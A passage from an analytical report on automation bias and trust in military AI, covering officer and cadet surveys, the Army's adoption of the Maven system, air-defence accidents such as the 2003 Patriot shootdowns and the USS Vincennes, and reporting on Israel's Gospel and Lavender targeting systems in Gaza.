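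Nearly all these averages are on the trusting side of neutral, although Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism. Only the highest level of civilian casualties pushed the average below neutral. Moving from the lowest level of casualties to the highest cut trust by 0.31, nearly three times the gain from moving from moderate to maximum precision. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, so more human control did not always increase their trust. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or France also had it.

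Lushenko emphasises international regulation, which raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. But American regulation raised it by almost the same amount, and the difference was not statistically significant. The officers clearly preferred some outside rules to none, and cared less about who wrote them.

Some of the officers' written comments raise legal concerns. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, a test that appears nowhere in humanitarian law. Another wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no accountable human. That standard is strict only if it means that 95 per cent of flagged targets must be real, and the software in the worked example fell far short of that.

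The design also limits what the answers show about trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the scenarios gave officers the results in advance, including how many civilians the system would harm. An officer who gives a low rating to a system with a high death toll may expect it to work exactly as described but still object to using it. In actual use, officers receive a recommendation before anyone knows the result.

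It is also unclear what kind of system the officers had in mind. They read about "a new AI-enabled military technology" that the Army used in a large war. The journal article treats their answers as evidence about strategic decisions. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account of the same survey, treats them as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at both levels, and suggests that sceptics repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. For targeting software, it would be more useful to repeat it by showing officers a single target nomination and the evidence behind it.

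### Cadets and other forces

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly if those contributed a lot to the mission. Lushenko treats this as a generational difference, but the senior officers also had decades of service, and many had been to war. The cadets may become more demanding after seeing a strike go wrong.

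Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. Kahn and colleagues read Lushenko's work on officers and cadets as evidence that both groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. In the podcast, Sparrow warned that growing up with computers is not a reason to defer to young people, because familiarity can also make people less critical than they should be. His colleague Adam Henschke added that people's trust in a system, whatever their age, does not show that the system deserves it.

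Evidence from outside these surveys is more limited. Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers at a staff college named broadly the same considerations as the American officers he surveyed. An earlier American study, by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, surveyed troops who call in and direct air strikes. These troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire, though drone operators disputed the findings. That preference suggests that a person who otherwise trusts a machine may want a human instead when friendly troops are in danger.

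### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

Kahn and colleagues measured West Point cadets' behaviour in an aircraft-recognition task, then asked them to respond to seven statements about AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points. Among comparable civilians, more agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. The cadets were also more worried about AI's dangers than the civilians, but more excited about it and more convinced that it has many beneficial uses.

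These views largely cancelled out in the overall trust score, which averaged 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians. Yet the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm less than half as often as the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues analysed 870 rounds in which the algorithm was wrong and found that a person's attitude score did not predict whether they would follow it.

That is the most direct evidence available on whether soldiers' stated trust predicts their mistakes, but the statements were about AI in general, not the algorithm in the task. Participants also responded to them after the task, which may have changed their opinions. The analysis pooled cadets with civilians, so it can't rule out a modest link among cadets alone.

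In the larger public survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that describing an algorithm as well tested mattered less to people who distrusted AI in general. A headquarters that relies on a supplier's test results to win over its staff may therefore persuade mainly those who were already inclined to trust the software.

Surveys can help those introducing a system learn what would make officers resist it, but they are a poor guide to how many errors those officers would catch in a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of such conditions. Officers may also give the answer their superiors expect, or be unaware of what influences them. Greipl writes in her article for the Lieber Institute that decision-support systems can frame a decision and steer users without their noticing. An officer influenced in this way could honestly report having made an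 independent judgement.

### How the 18th Airborne Corps came to use Maven

A case from the US Army shows more clearly how trust develops through use. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters whose units deploy at short notice, adapted the Maven Smart System for artillery and other long-range strikes. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched an exercise.

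The corps built the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement and now takes place three times a year. Soldiers practised the whole process, from finding a target and checking that it was lawful to getting approval and assigning a unit to fire. They began with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so the people who would have to use a new feature soon tried it.

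Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what annoyed them. Some of the engineers deployed abroad with the corps. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme sometimes gave two companies the same task and compared the results. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

Senior officers protected the project and set its aims. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently the unit handled targets rather than by whether the software met technical milestones. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who ran the work day to day, knew artillery, AI and government contracting well enough to deal directly with soldiers, engineers and officials.

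Many soldiers were unconvinced at first, and one told the researchers that the system didn't work. Probasco reports that experience overcame these doubts. The soldiers remained critical users, and later switched off algorithms on purpose when they saw accuracy fall. Of the behaviour in these studies, this comes closest to calibrated trust. The exercises probably made this easier, since a unit firing at practice targets gets feedback that is often missing after a real air strike.

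A cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split that work equally, with only one person looking at each target, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

Probasco wanted to know what had made the project succeed, so her study doesn't compare the corps with a unit that adopted similar software badly. Many of the people she interviewed had helped build the system. She gives no figures for how often the system made wrong recommendations or how often soldiers caught them. The study is good evidence of how a sceptical unit became willing to use a system, but much weaker evidence of how carefully its members checked each target.

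Other officials' comments also suggest slow acceptance. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*, the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C". An Army official later told DefenseScoop that exposure to tools such as Maven had driven much of their spread, in some cases down to platoons. But use is a weak sign of trust once an organisation requires it. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record in 2026. Officers who dislike Maven may now have little choice but to use it, though they can still reject its recommendations.

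### Blame and careers

An officer's willingness to reject a recommendation may depend on the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that commanders could use AI to shield themselves from blame. A commander who follows personal judgement and is wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who wrongly follows the software can reply that the force had supplied no better tool.

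A log of the software's recommendations strengthens that incentive. Suppose the software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher and recommends a strike.

| Commander's decision | What the vehicle was | What the commander may face |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Launcher | Credit for a successful strike |
| Approve | Water tanker | An inquiry, with the software's label as a defence |
| Reject | Launcher, which later fires | An inquiry, with the software's label as evidence against the commander |
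| Reject | Water tanker | Usually nothing, because nobody finds out |

An officer who rejects a bad recommendation may save a family but gets no credit, because no strike took place and nobody investigates. If the officer rejects a good recommendation, there is a record that the machine was right. An officer who thinks mainly about their career therefore has a reason to approve doubtful targets, even if they don't trust the software.

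Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which would favour holding fire. Lushenko expects that leaders who adopted a machine's advice and then lost a war could face anything from censure to removal from command. The log can also count against an officer who approves, if it shows that the officer spent ten seconds on the review and dismissed a warning about a clinic. The legal test is whether relying on the software was reasonable, so having agreed with the software is a weaker defence in court than it may be before a superior who asks only whether the officer followed procedure.

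Some commanders may respond by avoiding the record. If ignoring a recommendation is dangerous, a cautious officer might not ask for one, or might settle the matter by telephone before opening the software. The officer would remain free to decide but could miss a warning that civilians were nearby, and investigators would have less to examine afterwards.

There is little evidence on how much these incentives matter. Hay cites a study in which people who relied heavily on AI passed responsibility to it and spent less time evaluating its explanations. Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, and suggests that such approval might shield commanders from blame. The link between favouring approval and trust was statistically weak, and those officers may have seen approval as a sign that the technology was lawful. The survey results don't show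 whether officers expected blame for following or rejecting a recommendation.

Hay wants the Army to study such behaviour at its combat training centres, for example by comparing rested units with sleep-deprived ones and by varying how the software displays its confidence. Commanders could also use exercises to test the effect of blame, by telling some officers that they would have to justify every rejection and others that they would have to justify every approval. In real operations, a headquarters could investigate a sample of rejected nominations as thoroughly as it does bad strikes, so that officers who had spotted a water tanker would get some credit for it.

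## Accident investigations of automated air defence

Armed forces seldom publish detailed inquiries into mistaken strikes, but several air-defence accidents are well documented. In these cases, people decided whether to fire, and they had minutes at most, far less time than a headquarters has for a planned strike.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's software had labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had shown it coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

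The software classified objects partly by how they flew, using criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide. These were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq.

The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer. Its encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The missing reply was one of the criteria for labelling something a missile, so it could not serve as a separate check on the label.

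A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, but it concluded that the rules were too weak to protect a misidentified friendly aircraft.

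On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile near Karbala. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) describes how the battery alerted a command centre, which also marked the jet as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. But both batteries used the same type of system, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

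The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, said the Patriot's design did not suit this war. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mislabelled one in 4,000 of those sorties as missiles (an invented rate), crews would have seen about ten false missiles along with the nine real ones. About half the missile labels would have been wrong, as with the flagged names in the worked example.

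The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted IFF and sharing data better between air-defence systems. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the IFF after it performed badly in many exercises. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the RAF inquiry's recommendations, which included an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The American changes were slower, and SpaceNews, a trade publication, reported after the board's findings came out that the Pentagon still had more to do.

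### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team used tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, to reconstruct the flight's seven minutes in the air. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting the type of code airliners use.

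The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. They had some reason to expect one, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield where the flight began. Intelligence reports had also warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The airliner took off 27 minutes late, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor of the control room.

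The F-14 label came from a misleading instrument reading. The sailor who handled identification selected the aircraft on a device that reads IFF codes, but the device kept picking up signals from near the airfield instead of following the aircraft. It briefly received a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor reported a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large screen. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, but the label stayed on the screen.

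When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, another sailor began reporting that it was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor had confused altitude with range, which was falling. The air-defence officer next to Rogers passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers was watching the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

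Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. By then he had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

### Hostile intent and unanswered warnings

According to a less heavily censored copy of the Department of Defense report, the rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Crews had to label everything that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The accompanying guidance for captains said that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack and that a suicide attacker might behave normally until the last moment.

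That warning made it hard to establish that an aircraft was harmless. An airliner would normally follow an air corridor and send a civilian code, but an attacker posing as an airliner might do the same. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used this reasoning to defend Rogers when reviewing the inquiry.

The crew also treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostile intent. The Vincennes had sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian one. The ship addressed its warnings to an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" and gave the aircraft's course and speed, so a pilot who heard them might not have known they were meant for him. Airliners usually lack equipment to detect a fire-control radar, so locking one on to the aircraft would probably not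 have warned the pilot.

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement and no punishment. He proposed that warnings include the aircraft's code, altitude and position relative to a landmark. He also wanted altitude on the large screens, an IFF device that could follow the selected aircraft, and training with airliners among simulated threats. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* described leaked findings that faulted the crew rather than Aegis, but several of Fogarty's recommendations concerned the equipment, and a display can make mistakes more likely even when its data are accurate.

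### Too much reliance and too little

| | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | An incoming missile, wrongly | A climbing aircraft with a civilian-type code, correctly |
| What the crew believed | An incoming missile | A diving F-14 |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Under four minutes |
| A check that might have helped | A wider view of the airspace | A look at the altitude on a console |
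| Legal basis for firing | Self-defence against a missile | Self-defence against apparent hostile intent |

The Tornado case fits the usual description of automation bias, although the crew had little information they could use to challenge the label. The Vincennes case is often presented as the opposite, in which the crew failed to trust a system that was correct. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

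Algorithm aversion probably doesn't explain why the crew neglected the correct altitude, because nothing in the inquiry suggests that they saw it and decided that Aegis was wrong. Rogers and his air-defence officer relied on colleagues instead of looking at the altitude themselves, and the officer later said that he had "no reason to doubt them". The same crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 because they trusted another instrument reading too much.

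Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian-type code, which military aircraft can also send. Some later accounts say Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew had to judge what the aircraft was.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and could have attacked from its true altitude. If Crowe was right, the rules of engagement and the fear of attack might have led to the shootdown even if the crew had read the display correctly.

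### Does doctrine explain the difference?

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown's CSET, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace the contrast between Patriot and Aegis to differences between the Army and the Navy. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, and critics described its crew training as rote drills. Operators had also gained confidence in the system from its success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the wrong target, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the error. The Navy has several qualified sailors work to identify a contact even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and its training stresses that equipment can fail.

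The evidence about the Patriot is fairly strong, because the RAF board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army trained crews to trust the system. The evidence about Aegis is weaker. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it can't show what that crew had learned. Also, under the manual, sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply should assume the contact is an enemy, so a Patriot crew that followed this advice would still have fired at the Tornado.

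The accidents themselves add little support for the claim. A crew that shoots down a friendly jet the system has wrongly labelled a missile will usually have accepted the label, while a crew that shoots down an airliner when the system's data are correct must have misread, ignored or overruled them. Whether the crew's error was to accept the system's output or to depart from it therefore depends largely on whether the output was correct, and the pattern would look much the same if both services had identical doctrine.

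The frigate USS Sides, another US Navy ship near the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, and two people on board recalled concluding that it was a passenger flight. But the Sides was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so stress and position may explain why the two crews judged the aircraft differently better than doctrine or equipment does.

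In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, then nearly hit a second jet. Both aviators in the downed aircraft ejected and survived. The error resembles the Patriot shootdowns, but it happened in the Navy, the service that supposedly favours human judgement. Janes reports that the Navy blamed too little integrated training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion within it, and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up about a mistake). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds rushed training and failed equipment. None of these findings shows whether the cruiser's crew trusted Aegis too much or too little.

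Two famous accidents show how doctrine could contribute to a disaster, but they don't show how often it does. A better test would put Army and Navy crews through the same simulated attacks, with some labels right and some wrong, and count how often each crew accepted a wrong label or rejected a right one. The services could also compare near misses and cases in which a crew correctly overruled the system.

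### What inquiries reveal, and where hindsight misleads

Participants in experiments usually have working equipment and clear instructions. Accident investigators can examine the orders, and can find out that a battery's radio equipment was still in transit or that an officer on the Vincennes had not completed the qualification for his post. No laboratory study of whether people follow advice would have shown that the Patriot's criteria were too broad for Iraq, or that a ship's main screen left out altitude.

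Recorded data also help investigators to test witnesses' memories. One member of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet when the missiles struck, but the Aegis tapes showed it at 13,500 feet. It passed 7,800 feet about half a minute later, as it fell towards the sea. However, investigators could not recover from the tapes what Rogers and his senior officers had done at their own consoles.

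Investigators may also depend on the organisation they are examining. Fogarty was a senior officer at US Central Command, which ordered the inquiry and reviewed it first. The next reviewer was Crowe, who had told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty's findings contradicted both statements. Investigators also lacked the flight recorder and wreckage, which only Iran could readily have provided. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American diplomatic history association, places the ship in Iranian territorial waters, although its warnings had given its position as international waters. An inquiry focused on the last seven minutes can miss decisions that put the ship there.

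Once people know how an accident ended, the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. A Patriot crew that waits for a track's label to change may save a friendly jet, but the crew may die if the track really is a missile. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials called the Gettysburg shootdown preventable. It may have been, but that does not show that the crew could have recognised the danger with what they knew. Investigators also rarely examine the days when the same broad criteria, tired crew or poor display caused no accident. Without that comparison, they cannot tell how much each factor raised the risk.

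Correcting one error can also make the opposite error more likely. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy clarified that captains need not wait for an attacker to fire first. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers, whose ship, the Vincennes, shot down an airliner a year later. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but on the Vincennes the crew, not its computer, had introduced the false report that the aircraft was descending. A force that changes its procedures after an accident should test the new ones with wrong labels from the system and also with correct data that a crew under attack might misread.

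## Reports on Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Patriot and Aegis crews had to decide quickly because they thought an attack was coming. The Israeli officers who chose targets in Gaza in late 2023 mostly worked at bases in Israel, and many of the people on their lists were at home with their families. Yet one of those officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name. Fogarty's team could check the Vincennes crew's memories against recorded data, but outsiders cannot do the same with the Israeli accounts. Sylvia (2025) notes that the army has not allowed access to its systems. The evidence therefore consists mostly of anonymous testimony, military records seen by journalists, and the army's own statements.

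### What Gospel and Lavender are reported to do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other places to attack. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems in 2024, describes it as software built on hundreds of prediction algorithms. The software searches a huge store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts. One algorithm scanned thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

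Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, quotes him and adds that the file on a home includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill.

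Lavender identifies people as possible targets. According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), another investigation with Local Call, it uses surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software learns which features known members share, then looks for those features in everyone else. A book by an Israeli intelligence commander gives examples of features that a system of this kind could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Somebody then sets the score at which a person becomes a possible target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the resulting list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home.

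### What the officers allege

The Lavender investigation relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war. Four said the system had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer first had to cross-check the evidence about each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army decided it could bomb every member of Hamas's armed wing at home, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

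About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For a junior suspect, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women members. This check took 20 seconds and often meant listening to the person's voice. Afterwards, the army still estimated how many civilians a strike would kill.

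The check could catch a woman using a suspect's phone, but not what the same officer called the usual mistake, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people with the same name as a militant.

Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Three said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save its more expensive bombs.

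The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two, which would put much of it before the army approved the lists. Another recalled the limit of 20 deaths lasting for most of his service. The figure of 37,000 counts names at the system's peak, so it does not show how many people the army attacked.

### The army's account

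The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the claims that AI selects targets autonomously and that the army uses the tools in breach of international law. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes a process in which Gospel suggests objects that may be worth an analyst's time. Under this process, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion and decide whether the object is a lawful target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result.

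The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that it regularly updates the database and verifies its data, and that an entry is not enough to make someone a target. An operational commander, not intelligence staff, decides on strikes after considering operational, legal and humanitarian advice. The procedures require feasible precautions and a separate proportionality assessment for each strike, and they forbid approving strikes by category. The IDF also says the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

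In an earlier statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the army also denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by how closely they resembled known militants. Three people also described Lavender's scores to the Post.

Part of this dispute may be about what the name Lavender covers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, describes it as one of several databases of suspects' phone numbers and addresses. A database can hold scores that other software has calculated. In *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the British defence institute RUSI was also sceptical of early reports about Gospel,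 judging it unlikely that the army was using anything so sophisticated and autonomous.

Both accounts could be partly right, because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did during a few chaotic weeks. But they contradict each other on whether the army approved the shortcut. The officers say it did, while the army told the Times that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who tried.

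### What later reporting added

Later investigations support parts of the officers' account but show that practice varied. The Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced the requirement to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the paper that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation. But vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, so the 20-second check was not universal.

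Kingsley found similar differences. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in the armed wing. In other units, according to three officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. The newspapers may have shared some anonymous sources with +972, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

The Times also reviewed dozens of military records. It reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, hours after the attack began, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters. In previous conflicts the limit was often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. Another order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the army removed that cap two days later. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained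 lawful, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and the group's practice of hiding among civilians.

A documentary released in September 2026 takes its title, *NAZA*, from the army's term for expected civilian deaths. "Twenty Naza became a benchmark," one anonymous participant says in the film, according to The National (2026). In an article about the film, also titled *NAZA*, the directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. Yuval Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film is not fully independent of it. In *NAZA's allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) objects that the film shows only part of the process, and that intelligence and casualty estimates fed into decisions that others made. This is a fair caution about witnesses who worked on one step, but it doesn't address the evidence of written orders that set the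 limits.

### Four explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers with enough time and information still accept wrong names | Approval rates for identical files credited to software or to an analyst, some with planted errors |
| Pressure for volume | Checks get shorter and the required score falls when targets run short | Daily records of scores, review times and targets demanded |
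| Permissive rules | Many civilians die even when the target is the right person | Deaths per strike before and after a change in the limits, with the same software |
| Poor data | Careful reviewers repeat the software's mistakes unless they get new information | A second check of the same names from independent sources |

Some of the testimony points to automation bias. The officer who described the 20-second check said it became the routine after Lavender kept "getting it right". He also trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But an officer who checks only whether a suspect is male, because those are his instructions, is following a procedure and might privately think the name is wrong. The people who decided that a 90 per cent result made further checks unnecessary may be the ones who relied too much on the software.

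The sample was probably large enough. If 270 of 300 names were correct, the margin of error would be only three or four percentage points. A bigger problem is that, according to the +972 report, the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, so a ministry clerk who was not a fighter could count as a correct match. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers and staff of the Internal Security Ministry, which would make the software more likely to flag civilians.

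The result also applied only to the cutoff score in use at the time. The same officer said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short. In a hypothetical example, the original cutoff gives 20,000 names, of which 90 per cent are right, and a lower cutoff adds 17,000, of which 70 per cent are right. The full list then contains 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent, but staff might still quote an error rate of 10 per cent. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it.

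Part of the case for volume pressure is arithmetic. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 185,000 hours at five hours each, the top of the Post's range. The Post reported that the targeting centre had about 300 soldiers. Even if they all did nothing else for 12 hours a day, the five-hour checks would take them more than seven weeks. An army that wanted to attack tens of thousands of junior fighters within a month therefore could not have spent five hours on each, whatever its officers thought of the software. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's list might have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each person.

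Pressure also came from senior leaders. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army didn't have that many approved targets, he reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets." Five officers told the Times that the army had encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of targets each day.

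The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander whom Israel attacked in two wars, shows the effect of the rules most clearly. In 2014 the army telephoned his neighbours and fired a warning shot at the house, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. The army had identified him correctly, and by +972's timeline it had not yet approved Lavender's lists. A lower limit on civilian deaths might have saved the family, but better software or a more sceptical analyst could have done so only by changing the estimate of who was inside.

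The army also changed the limits while it was still using Lavender. An officer told +972 that when the army cut the number of permitted deaths from 15 to five, attacks became "really difficult" because whole families were at home. This suggests the limit was stopping strikes that officers would otherwise have carried out. Bombing also fell sharply in 2024, but by then the army was saving ammunition and had already destroyed many homes, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the rules.

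The civilian share of deaths also cannot show how often targets were misidentified. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports a figure that could arise without any misidentification. If every strike killed one fighter and five civilians, 83 per cent of the dead would be civilians. Strikes on less crowded houses could produce the same figure if more of the targets were wrongly identified as fighters.

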